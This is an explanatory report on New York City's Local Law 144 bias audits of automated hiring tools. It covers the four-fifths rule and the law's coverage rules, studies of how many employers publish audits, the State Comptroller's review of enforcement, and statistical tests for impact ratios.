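# What mandated bias audits of AI systems measure and miss

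## What a bias audit is and what the law requires

A bias audit evaluates how a system's outcomes differ between demographic groups, and is done by someone other than the firm that uses the system or the vendor that sells it. The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. The law requires a bias audit every year for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, and employers must post a summary of each audit on their websites. While the city was still writing the detailed rules, the research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, called the law one of the first anywhere to require an independent bias audit of an algorithmic system.

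The core of a summary is a table. The city's rules include a model, with illustrative figures, for a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews:

| Race or ethnicity | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
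| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

A similar table compares men with women, and another splits each racial or ethnic group by sex. Each table shows how much the share of people who advanced differed between groups in the auditor's data. A finding of discrimination would also require legal and statistical analysis and a good deal of information about the job. An applicant or a journalist who opens such a page probably wants to know whether the tool discriminates, and the last column looks like the answer. Some news outlets encouraged that reading. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 published audits, notes that when the law took effect, some outlets reported that companies would now have to prove that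 their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

### Adverse impact and the four-fifths rule

US employment law distinguishes intentional discrimination from adverse impact. An employer discriminates intentionally by treating someone worse because of race or sex. Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whatever the intention. A minimum height for warehouse staff applies to everyone but still turns away more women than men. Software can have the same effect without any record of an applicant's sex. A résumé screener that marks down gaps in employment will advance fewer women if more women than men in the pool took time out to raise children.

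Disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that a test can be unlawful even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, grew out of a dispute over written tests. Four federal agencies recounted the dispute in the preamble to their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let employers use professionally developed ability tests as long as they did not design, intend or use them to discriminate. Some employers took this as permission to use any professional test, however many minority applicants it shut out, if they did not intend to discriminate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the Act in the workplace, issued guidelines on testing in 1966. The government maintained that intent was irrelevant and that a test with adverse impact was unlawful unless the employer could justify it. The Supreme Court announced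 the same principle in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress confirmed it the following year.

A finding of adverse impact therefore does not settle whether a selection procedure is legal. Under the Guidelines, the employer can drop the procedure, change it, or justify it as a business necessity. Justifying it normally requires validation, which means providing evidence that results on the procedure are clearly related to job performance. An employer that conducts a validation study should also look for other procedures that would work about as well and exclude fewer people.

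To measure impact, auditors first calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. They then divide that rate by the rate of the group with the highest one to get the impact ratio. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and the men's is 1 because their rate is the highest. The group with the highest rate need not be men or white applicants. In a second example audit that the city published, Hispanic applicants have the highest rate and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58.

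The familiar benchmark for these ratios is the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 Guidelines. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, 40 women advanced, so their ratio is exactly 0.80 and not below the threshold. If 39 had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which is below it.

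The agencies meant this as a screening rule. They called it a "rule of thumb", denied that it was a legal definition of discrimination, and described it as a practical device for keeping enforcement staff on serious discrepancies. During the consultation some employers and professionals had asked for a test of statistical significance instead, while some civil rights groups complained that the four-fifths line would let unlawful discrimination through. The agencies rejected both positions. Most employers, they reasoned, do not hire or promote enough people in most jobs for statistical significance to be the main test. (A software vendor with data from many employers has no such shortage, so the argument is weaker for the audits New York now requires.)

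They also allowed exceptions to the threshold. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive brought in an unusual pool of applicants.

New York City uses the Guidelines' calculations but leaves out most of their other provisions. Federal agencies look first at the whole selection process for a job and usually leave its parts alone if the process shows no adverse impact overall. The city's audit examines only one part, the tool, and can combine applicants for different jobs. The city also doesn't require validation, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the people the tool advances do the job any better. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC has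 been preparing to rescind the Guidelines.

### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules bar employers and employment agencies from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and they have posted a summary of the audit. Such a tool is software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a human decision on hiring or promotion. Screening counts as a decision, so a tool that only picks people for interviews also needs an audit. The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (the Department, or DCWP in many documents) enforces the law and wrote the rules after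 publishing two drafts.

The groups come from the EEO-1 report, a federal form on which employers have reported their workers' race and sex to the EEOC. The form has two categories for sex and seven for race and ethnicity, which makes fourteen combinations. The auditor must compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two together. The categories leave out age, disability and pregnancy, and Gerchick and colleagues cite research by Groves and others that traces the narrow list partly to industry lobbying. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the data collection, as Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. The city may therefore have to write the categories into its own rules.

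The auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for every group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above the median of the whole sample. If the tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats the calculation for each type. The figures should come from historical data, meaning records of real applicants the tool assessed. The auditor may use other data, which the rules call test data, only when there are too few such records for a "statistically significant" audit. The Department has left auditors to interpret that phrase. The auditor must also report how many of the people assessed were left out of the calculation because their sex or race is unknown.

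An auditor may also omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary explains why and still gives the category's numbers and rate. The 1978 Guidelines have a similar exemption for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant labor force. The city instead applies the threshold to the audit's own data, which depend on who applied and whose records the auditor received. In the résumé-screening model, the only ratio below four-fifths is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. They are 0.7% of the sample, so the auditor could have left their ratio out. If one more of them had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90, so leaving it out would not necessarily have hidden a real disparity.

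The employer then publishes a summary on the employment section of its website, or links to one from there. It must contain:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool;
- the source of the data, with an explanation;
- the number of people in each category and the number whose category is unknown;
- the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios.

It has to stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool. The full audit report can remain private.

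At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify applicants who live in the city and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough, and it need not name the position. The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but the Department's rules do not require the employer to provide an alternative process. Applicants can also find out, from the website or by written request, what type of data the employer collects for the tool, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them.

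Penalties are modest, at up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so thirty days of use without an audit would cost an employer at most $44,000. Failing to notify a candidate is also a separate violation. For a company with thousands of applicants, the fines for missing notices could be larger than those for missing audits if the Department counted each candidate separately.

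### No passing mark

Neither the law nor the rules set a ratio that a tool must reach. An employer can post an impact ratio of 0.3 for one group, keep using the tool, and comply fully with Local Law 144, while an employer that posts nothing breaks the law even if its tool advances every group at the same rate. The Department's second example of how to do the calculation, for a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", lists ratios of 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men without comment.

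The Department has confirmed this reading. In its list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it addresses whether an employer has to stop using a tool when the audit seems to indicate a disparate impact, and answers that the law requires no specific action on the results. Employers remain subject to federal, state and city laws against discrimination, and applicants keep whatever right they have to sue. The Department passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights rather than pursuing them itself.

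Any pressure on an employer with a poor ratio therefore has to come from readers of the table, who may be applicants, reporters, the Commission, or lawyers looking for a case. This gives employers a reason to want good ratios, but also a reason to avoid having a table at all, and a first fine of $500 does little to discourage that.

Other jurisdictions have different mandates. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited its discriminatory use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

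### The vendor, the employer, the auditor and the Department

Much of what goes wrong in these audits comes from the way the law distributes knowledge and responsibility among the parties.

The vendor built the tool, knows best how it works, and often has the data. In the city's résumé-screening example, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor records it has collected from several employers. Yet the law does not require the vendor to ensure that an audit happens. The vendor's interest is commercial. It wants a table that reassures customers, and one audit for all of them is cheaper than one for each.

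The employer is responsible for complying with the law, though it may understand little about the software. It knows which jobs its recruiters use the output for, what cutoff they apply, and how often they overrule it, but the summary doesn't have to include any of this. It may not know its applicants' race and sex if it never asked. It wants to fill vacancies without creating evidence for a lawsuit, and it makes the initial decision about whether the law covers its software.

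Auditors must be independent. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. But the Department does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, and a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product. Auditors may find that producing a sound result conflicts with winning the next contract. The auditors Groves and colleagues studied said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording gave bad actors room to cherry-pick, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues.

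The Department probably knows the least. Employers post their summaries on their own websites, and the law does not make them file a copy with the city. Gerchick and colleagues found no public repository and spent hundreds of hours looking for audits. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the then commissioner told the City Council in June 2025 that the Department had received no significant number of complaints (Mayuga, 2025). That means little, because the Department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation, which an applicant who never received a notice will struggle to supply. Mayuga also said that the agency was no expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and took an "education-first approach".

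Six months later the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, judged the Department's enforcement "ineffective" and criticized its handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the Department now has more money and staff, a research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools before the Department contacts them.

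## Deciding whether a tool is covered, and which firms publish

An employer that uses hiring software must first decide whether Local Law 144 covers that software. It doesn't have to file the decision with the city or explain it to applicants. If it decides the software isn't covered, it won't commission an audit or post anything, and nobody will review its reasoning unless the Department investigates.

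### What counts as a covered tool

The Department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) details the two parts of the definition, which concern how the software works and how the employer uses it.

For the technical half, the software must predict something about a candidate, such as likely success in the job, or sort candidates into groups. A computer must also have at least partly chosen the inputs and their weights to make the result more accurate. A points system whose weights a recruiter set by hand is therefore not covered, even if it eliminates most applicants. Neither are programs that only transcribe interviews or convert résumés from one format to another. The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, which seems to leave out software that searches online profiles for people to invite to apply.

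The second half explains when a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The employer must do one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone, with no other factors considered;
- give the output more weight than any other criterion;
- use the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

The second of these is the one that mostly matters to an employer with a human somewhere in the process. Suppose a company ranks applicants on a software score, a recruiter's rating and years of experience. It needs an audit if the software score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, but not if each counts for a third, although the software is the same and the ranking may barely change.

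A criterion's weight on paper can also differ greatly from its influence. Suppose the three equal criteria are the software score, a professional license and permission to work in the United States. Nearly all applicants have the license and the permission, so those two add the same amount to their totals and the score alone decides their order. The employer can still truthfully describe the score as one of three equal factors. Consumer Reports, in *New Research*, gives the example of a company that uses AI to analyze candidates' voices and body language but also considers a couple of equally important factors. That company is "off the hook", and if the hiring manager pays most attention to the AI's output, outsiders have no obvious way to find out.

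When recruiters have a large number of applications and a ranked list, they may well read only the top of the list, whatever weight the written procedure gives to the ranking. In comments collected on the rule's official page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital system NYU Langone Health asked the Department to consider exempting health care. It wrote that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one fiscal year, about 29 for each, and needed data analytics to process them.

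Because the second half of the test concerns the employer's procedures, two employers can use identical models and have different legal duties, as Wright and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* (2024). An applicant to both could find an audit at only one. Some employers also seem to have misread the test in their own favor. The study found career pages stating that the company did not rely *solely* on automated tools, which rules out only the first of the three uses. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered.

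### How rulemaking narrowed the definition

The City Council's text did not define "substantially assist". On an ordinary reading, a score that a recruiter consults alongside a résumé could well substantially assist the decision. Under the Department's rule, it does so only if it outweighs every other factor or is used to overrule the recruiter.

The Department published its first draft in September 2022 and a second that December, after hearing from employers, employment agencies, vendors, law firms and advocacy groups. It said it had changed the definition of a covered tool in the second draft "to ensure greater focus". Groves and colleagues studied the public comments and, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, concluded that industry lobbying helped shape the definition.

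In April 2023 the final rule broadened the technical half of the definition. The second draft had covered only software whose inputs and parameters were refined through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, which are ways of checking a model on examples it has not learned from. Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* explains that the Department dropped that condition, which brought more kinds of software under the definition. But the Department's list of final changes includes none to the other half, which tests how an employer uses the output. A tool has to meet both halves to be covered, so the change makes no difference to an employer that relies on the use test to stay exempt.

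### A search of 391 employers

In the fall of 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers had posted an audit or a notice to applicants. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking through company websites and profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, and recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice. The researchers then checked these records and discarded the false positives.

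| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. Some employers with the same vendor had posted the same document, so the 18 audits gave the researchers 13 different reports to analyze.

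The sample was not typical of New York employers. It came from companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, companies ranked among the top 100 internship providers, and employers the researchers had identified in a pilot study. The pilot's purpose was to collect audits, so including its employers probably raised the share of the sample that had posted one. But the students may have undercounted notices, because they didn't submit applications and some employers may notify only people who apply.

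The students could also have missed documents that employers had posted. Employers put them in page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs, often among privacy notices and diversity reports. Students often ran out of time after clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Only 31% of the records they thought might be audits were audits. An applicant without training would presumably do worse.

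Consumer Reports then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them and two supplied audits. The remaining company said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, did not use them for jobs in New York City, so the law affected its hiring without producing an audit.

### Why a missing audit is not a violation

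The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which no audit is posted and an outsider cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or the law did not apply. They refused to conclude that 95% of these employers broke the law, and they list seven explanations for finding no audit. The right-hand column below applies the city's rules to each.

| Why the search found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
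|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and has chosen not to post it | Yes, if the tool is covered |
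| It sends notices by email or post | Not as to the notice, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents where few would find them | Possibly, since the posting must be "clear and conspicuous" |

An outsider can't tell which employers use a covered tool, so the study can report the share of employers that posted an audit, but not the share of covered employers that did. If only 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used a covered tool, 14 audits would suggest that about 70% had complied. If 200 did, the figure would be 7%. Some of the 14 audits may also come from cautious employers whose tools the law doesn't cover.

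Null compliance describes what the public knows about whether an employer complied. Legally, the employer has either met its duties or not.

### How Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits

The largest collection of published audits comes from Gerchick and colleagues, a team of six from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities. They searched periodically for about 18 months, starting when enforcement began in July 2023. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or jobs.

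The researchers searched employers' career pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, ran keyword searches, and compared their list with those of other researchers. They also searched auditors' websites, where one audit often led to several more by the same firm. This was probably the only practical way to build a collection, but it will have overrepresented auditors who display their clients' results.

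Audits were also hard to preserve, because employers and auditors often posted a new one at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier figures. The rules require employers to publish their most recent audit, but not to archive earlier ones. The team began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared from its website before they had saved it, so they had to leave it out. Without those copies, a researcher could not check whether a tool's ratios had improved from one year to the next.

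The collection includes audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, or roughly ten firms. Gerchick and colleagues contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap doesn't measure noncompliance, because some applicant tracking software only stores applications and schedules interviews, some companies may not hire in New York, and others will have decided that their recruiters give the software too little weight for the law to apply. The collection also includes only the audits the researchers could find. Their analysis of the 116 audits is the best available evidence about published audits, but it can't show what the unpublished ones would look like.

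### The State Comptroller's audit

The Department can question employers, unlike a student who has only a web browser. On December 2, 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how well the Department had used that ability between July 2023 and June 2025.

The Department received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period, according to the news site Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general information line. DLA Piper reports that operators misrouted 75% of those calls, which never reached the Department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the test calls were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools.

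The Comptroller also checked the Department's compliance reviews of 32 companies that had posted audits. The Department had found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The Department had a formal workbook for such reviews and access to technical experts at the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but it had used neither to decide whether a company had broken the law.

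Two public bodies read the same audits and reached very different conclusions. The 17 violations are only potential, and one company could account for several, so it doesn't follow that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

The Department took the names of the 32 companies from publications by Cornell researchers and the ACLU, so all of them had already posted an audit and made some effort to comply. Neither review could establish how many other employers used a covered tool and had posted nothing.

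In its reply, the Department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources as its reason for relying mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better records, more consultation with the technical office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to:

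- research why it received so few complaints;
- set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about;
- fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, though it might review some of them.

The Department's reassurance that most employers comply is therefore weak evidence. Most test complaints never reached it, its own review had missed most of what the Comptroller flagged, and it did not intend to look systematically for employers that had posted nothing. It would have seen little evidence of non-compliance whether violations were rare or common. The Department may still be right, and with so little money and expertise, relying on complaints may have seemed the only affordable way to choose cases.

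Accounts differ on how much power the Department has. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law does not give it proactive powers to investigate or to demand documents. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the Department rarely used it. According to WilmerHale, the Department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. Subpoenas for internal hiring procedures would be particularly useful because those procedures could show how much weight recruiters gave a score.

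### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the Department in January 2026 and quickly made its enforcement more aggressive. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes his first three months. The Department sued a delivery platform over alleged wage theft and announced a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery companies. It also won a judgment, including more than $2.2 million in penalties, against an employment agency for charging job seekers illegal fees. None of the actions Gibson Dunn lists was brought under Local Law 144, although the law covers employment agencies.

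The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in a speech shortly before a New York City Council hearing in October, Levine set out a strategy for regulating AI that emphasized enforcing existing laws. The Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees.

Even so, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026, nearly three and a half years after enforcement began. The Comptroller found some enforcement actions in the earlier period but described them as rare and lacking detail, and found that the Department had not followed up to check that employers fixed the problems. Levine's record in other fields suggests that enforcement could change quickly. But the audits published so far come from years when an employer that posted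 nothing had little reason to expect a penalty.

### The price of silence

Suppose an employer commissions an audit and learns that one group's impact ratio is 0.6. The employer can publish the results and comply with the law, or withhold them and risk a fine.

Posting the table would give a lawyer with a client in the disadvantaged group evidence to start a case, because the city requires the same calculations that an investigator would use to look for adverse impact. The employer could still defend itself by showing that the tool measures something the job requires, but that takes time and money. Publishing a good ratio has no matching benefit, because no federal agency has promised to leave an employer alone for doing so.

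Not publishing can also be expensive in theory. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a full year at about $547,000. That is more than the $365,000 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, agreed to pay in 2023 to settle a federal suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A large discrimination case could cost far more than either amount, but an employer's reason for not publishing would have more to do with how likely a fine or a lawsuit is than with the maximum cost of either.

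In a made-up example, an employer that publishes nothing has a 1% chance of being fined the full $547,000, an expected cost of about $5,500. If publishing a low ratio creates a 2% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million, the expected cost of publishing is $20,000, so the employer saves money on average by breaking the law. If the chance of the fine were 10%, publishing nothing would cost about $55,000 on average, and publishing would be cheaper. The advice of an employer's lawyers should therefore depend heavily on whether they expect the Department to enforce the law, and until 2026 they had little reason to expect that.

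The legal risk of publishing a low ratio has also changed. When Wright and colleagues were writing in 2024, the EEOC might plausibly have pursued an employer that published one. That threat has probably weakened now that the agency is preparing to drop the Guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, but applicants can still sue. They can also sue an employer that doesn't publish, though they would have less reason to suspect the tool if they had never seen its ratios.

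### How selective publication changes the picture

If employers with low ratios are less likely to publish, the published audits will make the tools in use look better than they are. The effect can be large. Suppose 100 employers have covered tools, and 30 of them have a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group. If 20% of the other 70 publish, they produce 14 audits. If only 4% of the 30 publish, they add 1.2 audits on average. A researcher who collects every published audit will have about 15, and about 8% of them (1.2 out of 15.2) will show a low ratio, compared with 30% among all 100 employers.

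What distorts the result is the difference between the two publication rates. If both groups published at 20%, or both at 4%, the researcher would have few audits but would get the right share on average. In general, if *b* is the true share of employers with a low ratio and *r* is their publication rate divided by everyone else's, the share among published audits is

*br* / (*br* + 1 − *b*).

Here the true share *b* is 0.3 and the relative publication rate *r* is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, which gives 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. Other combinations of *b* and *r* could produce the same 8%. If employers publish regardless of their results, *r* is 1 and the true share is also 8%. If those with low ratios are a tenth as likely to publish, the true share is about 46%. A researcher can't tell which is right from the published audits alone, however many are collected.

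The real figures are similarly ambiguous. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the early audits, and only nine were below 0.8. (They also put the share above 0.8 at 96%, although nine out of 386 would make it nearly 98%.) These are ratios, not employers, so the figure can't be compared directly with the 8% in the example. A complete audit has up to 23 ratios, and three are always 1.00 because the leading group in each of the three tables is compared with itself. A single low ratio is therefore easily outnumbered. Employers also left out 20% of the ratios, saying the groups made up less than 2% of the data, and most of those were for Indigenous groups.

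The high share above 0.8 could mean that the tools are mostly fair by this measure. Vendors and their customers' lawyers know the four-fifths rule, and a vendor can test a product and adjust it before an audit. Employers with bad results may also have kept them private. Wright and colleagues mention mismeasurement as another possibility, and more than one of these explanations could be true.

The researchers thought that more than a few employers in their sample probably used a tool that fell below the four-fifths threshold, and some evidence supports this. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market fall below it, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit before the student search began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The company may have removed the audit because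 it stopped using the tool in New York, but it didn't answer the researchers' questions.

Selective publication is therefore quite likely, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate its extent. The auditors were drawing on work with their own clients, who may not be typical, and the withdrawn report is only one case. To estimate the effect, a researcher would need to know how many audits employers commissioned, how many they posted, and what the rest contained. The auditors have much of that information, but the law doesn't require them to give it to anyone except their clients.

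## Calculating the impact ratio and testing it against chance

An employer that does publish has to post a column of impact ratios, and filling it in takes only division. If *x*₁ of *n*₁ women and *x*₂ of *n*₂ men advance, their selection rates are *p*₁ = *x*₁/*n*₁ and *p*₂ = *x*₂/*n*₂. When the men's rate is higher, the women's impact ratio is

*R* = *p*₁ / *p*₂.

The ratio describes the people in the data exactly, but readers usually want to know how the tool would treat a much larger number of similar applicants, including next year's. Statisticians call the tool's long-run rates for such applicants its true rates. The observed rates differ from the true rates because luck partly decides who applies in any one year, so a tool whose true rates are equal across groups will rarely produce a ratio of exactly 1.00. The city's rules don't require the auditor to check whether luck could explain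 a gap.

### Tests and intervals

The usual check is the pooled two-proportion z-test. ("Pooled" refers here to combining the two groups, not to combining employers.) The auditor supposes that the tool treats both groups alike and estimates their common rate as *p* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). The test then divides the observed gap by the gap that chance would typically produce:

*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

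If the true rates are equal, *z* falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time, and by convention analysts call a result outside that range statistically significant. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to about 4 million applications that a single vendor, pymetrics, had screened with online games.

In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The common rate is 0.45, the typical chance gap is about 0.070, and *z* is 0.10/0.070, or about 1.42. A tool that advances men and women at the same underlying rate would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

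A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows which true ratios are compatible with the data. Analysts calculate it on the logarithmic scale, where half and double are equally far from 1:

ln *R* ± 1.96 × √[(1 − *p*₁)/*x*₁ + (1 − *p*₂)/*x*₂].

In the example, the square root is √(0.60/40 + 0.50/50) = 0.158, and ln 0.80 is −0.223. The interval runs from −0.533 to 0.087 on the log scale, which converts back to ratios of 0.59 to 1.09. Intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio in about 95% of samples. The tool may advance women at anywhere from about three-fifths of the men's rate to slightly above it.

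The table below applies both formulas to this example, to a much larger made-up one, and to two comparisons from the city's résumé-screening model. The shortfall is how many more people in the group would have advanced at the comparison group's rate.

| Group and comparison | Impact ratio | *z* | 95% interval | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 against 50 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 | 0.59 to 1.09 | 10 |
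| 4,500 of 10,000 against 5,000 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.08 | 0.87 to 0.93 | 500 |
| Native American women (7 of 17) against white men (215 of 412) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.44 to 1.40 | 2 |
| Black applicants (170 of 390) against white applicants (412 of 797) | 0.84 | 2.62 | 0.74 to 0.96 | 32 |

In every row, the size of the gap is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence that it is real. In the second, the ratio is well above four-fifths, but chance is not a credible explanation and 500 people are affected. The same mismatch appears in the city's own figures, where the four-fifths rule flags Native American women, whose ratio depends on 17 people and could easily be due to chance, but not Black applicants, whose gap would arise by chance less than once in a hundred audits.

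If the rates stay the same, *z* grows with the square root of the sample size. If 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women advanced, the ratio would still be 0.80, but *z* would be about 4.5.

Both formulas are approximations that become unreliable when very few people are selected or rejected. Fisher's exact test is the standard alternative. It holds the totals fixed and counts the possible ways to divide the selections between the groups. Suppose an employer selects three of 20 men and one of ten women, a ratio of 0.67. There are 27,405 ways to choose four people out of 30, and 16,245 of them include one woman or none. Random selection would therefore produce a result at least this unfavorable to women 59% of the time. The log interval also fails if nobody in a group advances, since zero has no logarithm. Analysts often add 0.5 to each count to avoid this.

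### False alarms in small groups

Suppose a tool has a true selection rate of 30% for two groups of the same size. Either group could come out lower, and the auditor would then divide its rate by the other's. On the normal approximation, the ratio falls below 0.8 this often:

| People in each group | Chance of a ratio below 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 47% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 500 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

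With 50 people in each group, the four-fifths rule wrongly flags a fair tool nearly half the time. False alarms are more frequent at lower selection rates, because fewer people advance and each one changes the ratio more.

The federal agencies expected this problem. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), a companion to the Guidelines that five agencies issued together, gives the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, and by the formula above its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.33. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black hiring rate would have been higher, at 20% against 18.75%. The agencies would not normally take action over a gap that a single decision could reverse.

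The agencies would change their minds if the lower rate continued over time. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's Guidelines also let them consider the procedure's impact over a longer period, or when used in the same way in similar circumstances elsewhere. In this example, *z* would pass 1.96 after about 15 rounds of hiring with the same figures. An employer that hires a hundred people a year could not collect that evidence in the 12 months between audits.

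Significance tests can have the opposite problem, missing real differences when groups are small. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, a test with 100 people in each group would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. An auditor who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it would need about 390 people in each group. With true rates of 10% and 8%, which also give a ratio of 0.80, the auditor would need about 3,200 in each group.

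Calculations like these could give meaning to the "statistically significant" audit that the city's rules mention. Taken literally, the phrase makes little sense, because significance describes a comparison between groups, not a dataset. A fair tool would give a significant result only by chance, however many records the auditor had. An auditor could sensibly read the phrase as requiring enough data to detect a ratio of 0.8 with a stated probability. But the City of New York lets the auditor decide whether there is enough data, and an auditor could also call a dataset insufficient for less convincing reasons.

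### Counting acceptances or rejections

The impact ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.98. But the tool rejects 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, so members of the second group are twice as likely to be rejected. The z-test gives the same result for pass rates and rejection rates, since the gap is two percentage points in both cases. With 1,000 people in each group, *z* would be about 2.6.

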